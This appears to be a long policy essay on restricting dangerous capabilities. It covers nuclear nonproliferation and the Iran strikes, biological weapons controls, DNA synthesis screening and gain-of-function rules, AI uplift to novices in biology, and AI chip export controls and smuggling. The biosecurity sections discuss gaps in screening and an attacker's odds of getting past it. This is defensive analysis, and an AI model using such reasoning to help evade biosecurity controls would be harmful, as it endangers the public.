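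The explanations fit together best if the scarcity of fissile material mainly slowed weapons programs and made them easier to detect. A government that wants a bomb has to spend years building plants to produce the material, and foreign intelligence agencies can often detect those plants. During those years, allies can offer protection, suppliers can refuse parts and enemies can threaten war. These measures would not have time to work if a bomb took a month to make.

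This way of limiting holders stops the states that want the bomb least. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia considered building one but stopped, and they would probably have been among the safer holders. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea feared for their survival and carried on. This approach may therefore have reduced the number of holders more than it reduced the risk. But a Swedish bomb might have led other countries to want one, and would have added to the nuclear material that somebody could steal.

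#### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and became a central figure in its weapons programme. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using a trading hub in Dubai and suppliers in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 Western authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

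Writing in Asterisk, Robichaud counts the Khan affair as evidence that the controls worked well. This seems generous, as Khan traded for well over a decade and it took intelligence agencies to break up his network. Still, the designs and many parts that Libya bought never gave it a working enrichment plant. Khan was an insider who abused his authorised access, first in the Netherlands and then in Pakistan.

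#### States that gave up what they had

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. In 1989, near the end of apartheid, its government decided to dismantle all six. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in the 1990s in return for economic help and security assurances. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so it is debatable whether these three were ever holders.

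Later events have made it harder to persuade governments to accept such bargains. Russia, which had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. Nuclear weapons might not have protected Ukraine or Gaddafi, but any government considering a similar bargain will know what happened to them.

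### Waltz and Sagan on whether more would be worse

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), Kenneth Waltz rejected the goal of keeping the number of nuclear states low. He argued that governments usually start wars because they expect to win with tolerable losses, and that they are often mistaken. In his view, nuclear weapons make that mistake much harder to make, because losing even a few cities would outweigh nearly any gain and an attacker can never be sure of destroying every enemy warhead first. A small arsenal is therefore enough to deter even a brutal or reckless leader, provided he wants to stay alive and in power. Waltz favoured a slow spread, which would give new holders and their neighbours time to adjust. In 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable by balancing Israel's arsenal.

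Scott Sagan replied that military organisations, rather than states, handle nuclear weapons, and that these organisations have their own routines, rivalries and secrets. Deterrence works only if nobody attacks a new nuclear state while its arsenal is still small, its weapons can survive a first strike, and nobody fires them by accident or without permission. Sagan thought that officers left to themselves would often fail on all three conditions. Many officers believe that war is coming anyway and would rather fight it early. They may also neglect dull, expensive work such as hiding missiles, and they have reasons to cover up mistakes.

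Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes mistakes by American nuclear forces, which had plenty of money and expertise. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the alarm for the start of a war instead. Pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles, and someone had to drive onto the runway, flashing his headlights, to stop them.

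Waltz answered that none of these accidents had led to a nuclear war, and that a state with a few weapons can look after them more easily than a superpower with thousands. Sagan thought luck had played a large part in this, and that new holders would have less money for safety and less warning of an attack by a neighboring state.

Conflicts between India and Pakistan have since provided a test of both theories. Both countries carried out nuclear tests in 1998, and a year later Pakistani troops crossed the dividing line in Kashmir near Kargil, starting a war that killed at least about 1,000 people. In Sagan's interpretation, Pakistani officers thought nuclear weapons would protect them from retaliation. Waltz's supporters note that the fighting stayed limited. The two countries fought again in 2025, and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India struck infrastructure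 connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

Waltz was mainly interested in how often states choose war, and Sagan in how often things go wrong, so they were partly talking about different quantities. Waltz could be right that nuclear weapons make war rarer, and their spread could still kill more people on average. If nuclear weapons prevented nine wars in ten but made the remaining one a hundred times as deadly, expected deaths would rise tenfold. Sagan also has a good argument about the early period, when a state is close to a bomb and its enemies are tempted to attack. Iraq, Syria and Iran have all suffered such attacks.

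### What the statistics can and can't settle

Most statistical studies of nuclear weapons and conflict compare pairs of states. Researchers record whether each pair fought in each year, then test whether the likelihood of fighting depended on how many of the two had nuclear weapons, after controlling for factors such as distance, alliances and relative power.

Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states from 1885 to 2000 in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009). When both states had nuclear weapons, war was far less likely, although they took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one had them, disputes and war were both more likely. So the benefit might depend on which other states have nuclear weapons, and a tenth holder could improve relations with one nuclear-armed rival while worsening them with several non-nuclear neighbours.

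In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reworked the earlier analysis. They noted that its result implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, an implausible figure. A standard model produces numbers like this when one group contains no wars, because the fit keeps improving as the estimated protective effect grows. With methods better suited to rare events, they found no significant difference in the chance of war between two nuclear states. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars.

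Studies with other designs have reached different conclusions. Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley (2007) looked only at international crises and found that those involving more nuclear states were less likely to end in serious violence. Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo (2009) tried to account for the fact that states in dangerous neighbourhoods are the ones that seek nuclear weapons. They found that having the weapons did little to change how often states got into disputes, though it seemed to increase their diplomatic influence.

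There is too little history to tell whether nuclear weapons prevent wars between the states that hold them. Counting from each state's first known weapon or test, the nine current holders had coexisted for about 1,600 pair-years by the end of 2025. If ordinary pairs of states fight one war per 1,000 pair-years and nuclear weapons made no difference, the chance of exactly one war in that time would be 32%. If the weapons prevented nine wars in ten, it would be 14%. The one war, Kargil, is therefore weak evidence either way, and some datasets may not count it, because the usual threshold for a war is 1,000 battle deaths.

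The pairs of nuclear-armed states are not independent trials, either. Britain and France were very unlikely to fight each other even without nuclear weapons, and the caution between the United States and the Soviet Union may have come as much from the memory of 1945 as from the weapons themselves. There are no cases of the outcome people fear most, a nuclear exchange between two armed states.

### An unequal bargain

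The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as lawful holders of nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them. In return, the five promised to work towards disarmament. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. The five made deep cuts for a time. According to Asterisk, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. All nine countries that now have nuclear weapons hold less than a quarter of that number together.

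The last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further.

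Nothing has replaced it. Russia offered to respect the old limits for another year, but the United States did not accept. Donald Trump wants a treaty that includes China, which refuses on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026).

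The treaty's members had met in New York that spring for their five-yearly review, which ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the collapse largely to one sentence, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupies, and the United States had done so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

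The five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled about one another's arsenals throughout the review conference, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the removed passages included a pledge of no first use, criticism of arsenal expansion, and the principle that the treaty's indefinite duration does not mean states may keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear states afterwards that they were wrong to expect other countries to keep their commitments regardless of whether the nuclear states kept theirs.

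She may be overstating the immediate danger. The five have been slow to disarm for more than half a century, and only North Korea has left the treaty, citing American hostility. Governments that gave up the bomb mostly did so for their own security, and the failure in New York does not change those reasons. The unequal bargain probably does more damage to inspection. Brazil and Egypt have declined to accept the Additional Protocol, and both complain that the nuclear states keep asking for more access while doing little about their own weapons.

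### The strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its inspection duties by not explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in soon after. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

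Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes, after which Iran suspended cooperation. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran agreed in September 2025 to let them back into undamaged sites, but abandoned the deal after European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions later that month. The United States and Israel began a second war on 28 February 2026. Intense fighting wound down in April, and talks in Switzerland in June produced no lasting settlement. In September the IAEA board voted 23 to three to refer Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto Security Council action.

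The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors could not verify the location or state of the 440.9 kg, or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. They have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that they still do not know exactly where the plant is. In early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

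Supporters can fairly say the strikes wrecked the core of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no good civilian reason to hold uranium enriched to 60%, and there is no public proof that it has built a weapon since. But the outside world now knows much less about the enriched uranium, the material that matters most, and a small stockpile is far easier to move and hide than an enrichment plant.

Earlier strikes don't clearly show what will happen next. Syria is not known to have rebuilt after 2007. In Iraq, according to the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, the 1981 attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret programme. Iran has at least as much reason to want a deterrent as it did before. Its members of parliament have discussed leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

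The attacks on Iran may weaken inspection in other countries too. Israel's 2025 attack came a day after the board's finding, and the war of 2026 began a day after the IAEA reported new activity near bombed sites. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* quotes Iran's envoy, who called the 2025 attacks proof of a "hidden agenda" behind the resolution. The claim is self-serving, and Iran has a long record of obstructing inspectors, but the system depends on governments believing that openness makes them safer. Some may now wonder whether an honest declaration could be used to choose targets. Bombs can destroy centrifuges, but inspectors are still needed to count the uranium, and they can get in only if Iran agrees.

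The number of nuclear states has stayed at nine since North Korea's first test in 2006. It did not change in 2026, even though the last agreed limits on the two largest arsenals ended and two nuclear states went to war with a state they feared would become the tenth.

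## Biological weapons: restricting materials when knowledge has spread

UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, a page from a UN regional disarmament centre, notes that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans possessing them, with no exception like the one the nuclear treaty makes for five states.

The two treaties also deal with cheating very differently. The IAEA has more than 2,000 staff, while the Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of a few people in Geneva and no inspectors. The Convention has no formal system for checking compliance, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Members can send voluntary reports instead, but many don't.

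A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022 about Ukrainian laboratories that had received American money, but only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

Governments did try to create an inspectorate, negotiating from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Experience in Iraq gives some support to both sides. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had much wider powers than the draft proposed, yet it took them until 1995 to force Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. They eventually succeeded partly by asking about bulk supplies that Iraq had imported and couldn't account for.

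Verification is back on the agenda as one of seven subjects before a working group that reports to a review conference in 2027, but an inspectorate looks unlikely any time soon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says the group had only five negotiating days left after its August session. Delegates had made progress on a body to follow new science but still disagreed sharply over exports. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others defended their right to refuse exports.

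### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three official custodians. In the same years it began the largest biological weapons programme in history and hid much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the Convention gave them no way to check.

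In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Convincing evidence of the wider programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and the experts never saw the main military laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

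Western governments found Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow before it started operating, but the treaty banning biological weapons failed badly in the Soviet case. The Soviet programme ran for more than fifteen years with a workforce the size of a town, and even a fatal accident didn't settle whether the country was breaking the treaty.

It's harder to say whether the ban held back any other state. Britain and the United States had given up their offensive programmes before the Convention existed, because they saw little military use for biological weapons and already had nuclear ones. As with nuclear weapons, states that never tried to build them have left little evidence of why.

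### Why biological materials are hard to guard

The bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors rely on works much less well for pathogens, because a thief can take a sample too small for anyone to miss and grow more. Many dangerous pathogens also live in animals or soil, so an attacker might not have to steal anything.

Inspectors also can't easily tell from equipment whether a site is making biological weapons. A centrifuge hall for enriching uranium has few innocent explanations, but vaccine factories, breweries and university departments all grow microbes. Defending against a disease also takes many of the same skills as spreading it. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet biological bomb and a small test plant made from ordinary commercial equipment to study the threat. Officials called the work defensive and therefore legal,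 but some arms control specialists disagreed. The Convention permits work for protective purposes, so the argument was about intentions, which inspectors can't measure.

Knowledge has spread further than anything else needed to make a biological weapon. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a newsletter article, notes that even the relevant genetic sequences of smallpox are already public. Because nobody can withdraw them, governments have concentrated on moments when a would-be attacker needs something from somebody else, such as a sample, a shipment, made-to-order DNA or a research grant.

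### Vetted laboratories and the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had made up. Having the bacteria wasn't a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded by regulating transfers of listed organisms and toxins, and in 2002 it extended the rules to cover possession. Laboratories that hold anything on the list must now register and secure it, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access.

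Export rules extend this control abroad. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement between 42 countries and the European Union, agrees on which organisms and equipment should need an export licence. China and Russia are not members. In the United States, both the list and the export rules remain in force. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the older rules on risky experiments, explicitly leaves both unchanged.

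These rules would probably have stopped Harris, but they are much weaker against people the authorities have already approved. In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and another 17 fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong suspect, a scientist who sued the government and eventually received millions of dollars in a settlement. It then traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland and concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked there on anthrax vaccines, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

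The FBI asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its laboratory work. The Academies' committee reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask but didn't prove it, and that the Justice Department had overstated the link. It also concluded that science alone couldn't establish the spores' source. The committee didn't examine the rest of the case against Ivins, such as his late nights in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

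These doubts matter more for Ivins's reputation than for the question of access. The committee accepted the FBI's identification of the strain, and investigators had found only about twenty laboratories that held it. Whoever sent the letters most likely worked in a laboratory with lawful access or got the material from one.

The government reacted by tightening the rules and spending far more on defence against biological attack. Each decision made sense separately, but the tighter rules made it harder for outsiders to get dangerous organisms while the spending gave more people authorised access to them.

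### Screening orders for DNA

A laboratory can order DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which posts back the physical molecule. This is very useful to researchers, but it could also give someone a dangerous sequence without a visit to a vetted laboratory. According to ChinaTalk, the usual safeguard is for the company to compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, check the customer if something looks suspicious, and then fill, delay or refuse the order.

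Companies at first screened nucleic acid orders voluntarily. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government issued its first guidance in 2010, and President Biden's administration later made screening a condition of federal research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required grant holders to buy only from companies that complied. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to revise or replace that framework. For the next year and a half, it was unclear what the rules would be.

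The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must use screening software that NIST, a federal standards agency, has tested. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers the benchtop machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA, which must generally block any job that an approved screener hasn't cleared. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

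The policy leaves a gap because it doesn't bind private buyers or the companies that sell only to them, and an attacker is unlikely to be using a federal grant. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private buyers may choose to screen everyone, but they don't have to. Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA manufacturer, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips the checks may win the order. He may be right, even though he has a commercial interest in rules that bind his competitors.

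Legislation could close the gap. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Tom Cotton that would make every gene synthesis provider screen its orders and customers. A House bill has a similar aim, and in mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still asking Congress to merge the two and pass the result. Support is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), written by an organiser of a June open letter, says the letter's signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with the leaders of DNA companies. Support is easy for the AI firms because most of the cost would fall on another industry.

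#### How much protection partial screening gives

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of providers will screen orders and 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened, and each of those caught a dangerous order nine times in ten, an attacker who picked a provider at random would fail 72% of the time.

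If a refusal has no consequences, the attacker's 28% chance of success on one attempt rises to about 81% over five. If the first refusal brings the police, his chance stays at 28%. An attacker who knew which companies didn't screen orders would have a better chance, so Monrad and colleagues want disclosures to leave some doubt about which ones do. On these numbers, the new duty to report suspicious orders may matter more than the refusals themselves.

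American screening standards also don't apply to companies abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA providers are in China, and a customer rejected by an American company could order from a foreign one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, arguing that foreign companies may adopt American standards to sell to American customers and noting parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. This is plausible for companies that want American business, but an attacker would probably choose other companies.

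A deeper problem is that screening itself may be getting weaker. Monrad and colleagues, who have spent years promoting it, say that recent technical advances have made it insufficient on its own. They are working on improvements, but say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped being robust enough.

### The bird flu dispute and limits on research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Natural H5N1 has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. Supporters said the work proved a pandemic was possible and would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the wild. Critics said the researchers had created the danger they were warning about and were now going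 to publish the instructions.

That December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the full methods. Scientists who needed the missing details were supposed to receive them, but officials couldn't find a workable and lawful way to share them. Many people had also seen the results already. Fouchier had presented his at a conference in September. The Dutch government insisted that he needed an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal.

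In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers were published in full by the end of June. No known attack has used either paper, and it is hard to tell how much they have helped surveillance.

The board stepped in too late, because by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the authors, their colleagues and the reviewers all know what is in it. Whoever pays for an experiment can intervene much earlier, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both of these. American policy has since concentrated on funding, although the rules on what to fund have changed several times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a new review system was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities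 had prepared for it. Trump's order, issued the day before, gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the system.

The policy was released on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months after the deadline, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could seriously damage society. Making a virus spread more easily is one of the seven, so the ban would probably cover the ferret experiments. Work that only might produce such a result needs a recommendation from a new independent review body. The suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 continues until the review system exists and agencies have issued their guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

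Earlier American policies relied heavily on lists of organisms, while the new one is based on what an experiment might do. Researchers can no longer avoid review by choosing something that isn't on the list, but the rule is also vaguer. Scientists have to judge their own proposals first, and can lose federal funding for up to five years if they get it badly wrong. The university's committee, the funding agency and the review body can then each object, so Bostrom and colleagues' warning about vetoes applies. The policy says it doesn't prohibit the development of vaccines and other defences, but a cautious university may still avoid such work when it is unsure what the rule covers.

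Most of these restrictions do not bind privately funded research. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and according to the policy, stopping them would take new legislation. The policy also suggests that journals might consider extra review. The ban does not cover work done purely on computers unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern, but the policy applies once someone proposes to make what the computer designed.

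### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

The strongest evidence that biological weapons are difficult to make comes from people who tried hard to make them. Aum Shinrikyo spent several years trying before it used nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had a great deal of money, members with scientific training and its own laboratories, and the police mostly left it alone. Between 1990 and 1995 it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but investigators have found no deaths from any of these attempts. The cult's anthrax was a practically harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

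Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned cult members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security. They attribute much of the cult's failure to missing tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a job and can't easily write down. The cult's leader made this worse by trusting loyal followers more than competent ones. The law contributed little to the failure, since Japan had hardly any rules at the time on who could hold dangerous organisms.

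It would be rash to assume that the next group will be equally bad at making biological weapons. Danzig and colleagues compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which several harmless clicks don't show that the remaining chambers are empty. If a lack of practical skill saved Tokyo, then anything that supplies that skill deserves close attention, and the main worry about AI is that it could do so.

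### What AI adds to a novice's chances

The best public test so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The other half also had the leading AI models of the time, with the safety classifiers (separate filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

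The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence of a benefit, but nine successes in total are too few to support a firm conclusion either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

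Other results look slightly better for AI. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a considerable help. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Small gains can add up over a long chain of steps, as in Sandberg and Nelson's model, but the estimate for completing all three central tasks was 1.32, no higher than for a typical task.

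Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with AI trusted it somewhat less as the weeks went by. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices are poorly equipped to spot such errors.

The trial gives no sign that mid-2025 models could produce the elevenfold rise in the number of capable people that Righetti, one of its authors, had modelled earlier. It can't rule out such a rise with late-2026 models, which are much more capable and can carry out long tasks with less help. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

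The trial also left out some of the difficulties of a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. Still, five people finished the central tasks with only the internet to help them. If skill is less of an obstacle than Aum's experience suggests, even without AI, then preventing an attack depends more on controlling materials.

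The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also found the overall effect uncertain. Several AI companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. But the practical obstacles to making one remain substantial, and nobody has good measurements of how much AI reduces them.

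Specialised biological tools, which predict or design proteins and other molecules, may be harder to restrict than chatbots. AI companies can limit a chatbot's biology functions, but nobody can do that for a tool that laboratories have already downloaded. The review cited findings that 23% of the leading tools had high potential for misuse, that most of those were fully open, and that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. For now, these tools seem more useful to trained scientists than to novices, but the anthrax letters suggest that trained scientists can be a threat too.

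AI could also make DNA orders harder to screen. Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and Gammack warns that an AI-designed sequence might be dangerous without resembling any of them. At the same time, AI could make controlling DNA orders more important by giving more people the skill to use what they order.

Even perfect screening would mainly stop outsiders. The Soviet Union had its own collections of organisms and its own factories, and if the FBI was right about Ivins, his employer had already given him everything he needed. Defectors or intrusive inspections are more likely to expose a state programme, and colleagues who notice something odd are more likely to expose an insider. Vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks work no matter who started the epidemic.

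## Finding what can be restricted in AI: chips, weights and services

Governments limit nuclear weapons by restricting fissile material, and biological weapons by restricting samples, DNA orders and research grants. In AI, the three obvious things to restrict are the advanced chips used to train and run models, the weights of the finished models, and the services through which customers use them.

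In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should restrict chips, weights and services, using methods borrowed from weapons control. States would track chips as they track enriched uranium, and would help companies guard weights as states guard weapon designs. AI companies would screen users as DNA companies screen orders. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. They don't think these methods would hold back the United States or China. For those two they rely on deterrence, with each country ready to sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate through AI. They also expect every restriction to fail sometimes, so they want several at once.

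### Advanced chips

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. Horowitz and Kahn describe how Nvidia dominates chip design, while TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, in data centres that are visible to satellites.

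Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Their chart compares models whose computing power differs by up to a thousandfold, so it is less useful for comparing two developers with similar budgets. Still, the correlation suggests that a small group would struggle to train a leading model in secret.

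Under the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to confirm that the chips were still there. Unlike uranium, chips could also help to enforce the restrictions. By timing signals from several known places, a chip could calculate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and switch itself off if it was in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling, but they don't think it could replace export controls.

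#### Smuggled chips and licensed chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By autumn 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, or to send them anywhere if the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another restricted country.

Smugglers have got around these rules on a large scale. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. The largest involves three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers and that at least $510 million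 worth went to China. One of the men pleaded guilty in November 2026, another has pleaded not guilty and the third is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers reached China.

American prosecutors also say the Super Micro defendants deceived the people sent to count the servers. This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on inspections, and perhaps the best argument for chips that can report their own location.

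*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) puts the total for four of the cases at about $974 million. This figure is rough because it adds the value of equipment in some cases to the payments a company received in another. It also leaves out smugglers who have not been caught.

Legal sales may have given China many more chips than smuggling did. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that the Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The sellers may not have shipped them all, and the H200, the Nvidia chip that Trump had agreed to let into China, is a step below the company's best. Even so, if the whole $974 million had bought chips at an assumed $25,000 each, the smugglers would have had about 39,000, roughly 4% of the number approved.

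A January 2026 US rule, published in the Federal Register, sets conditions on shipping a chip to China. Shipments cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and Chinese buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

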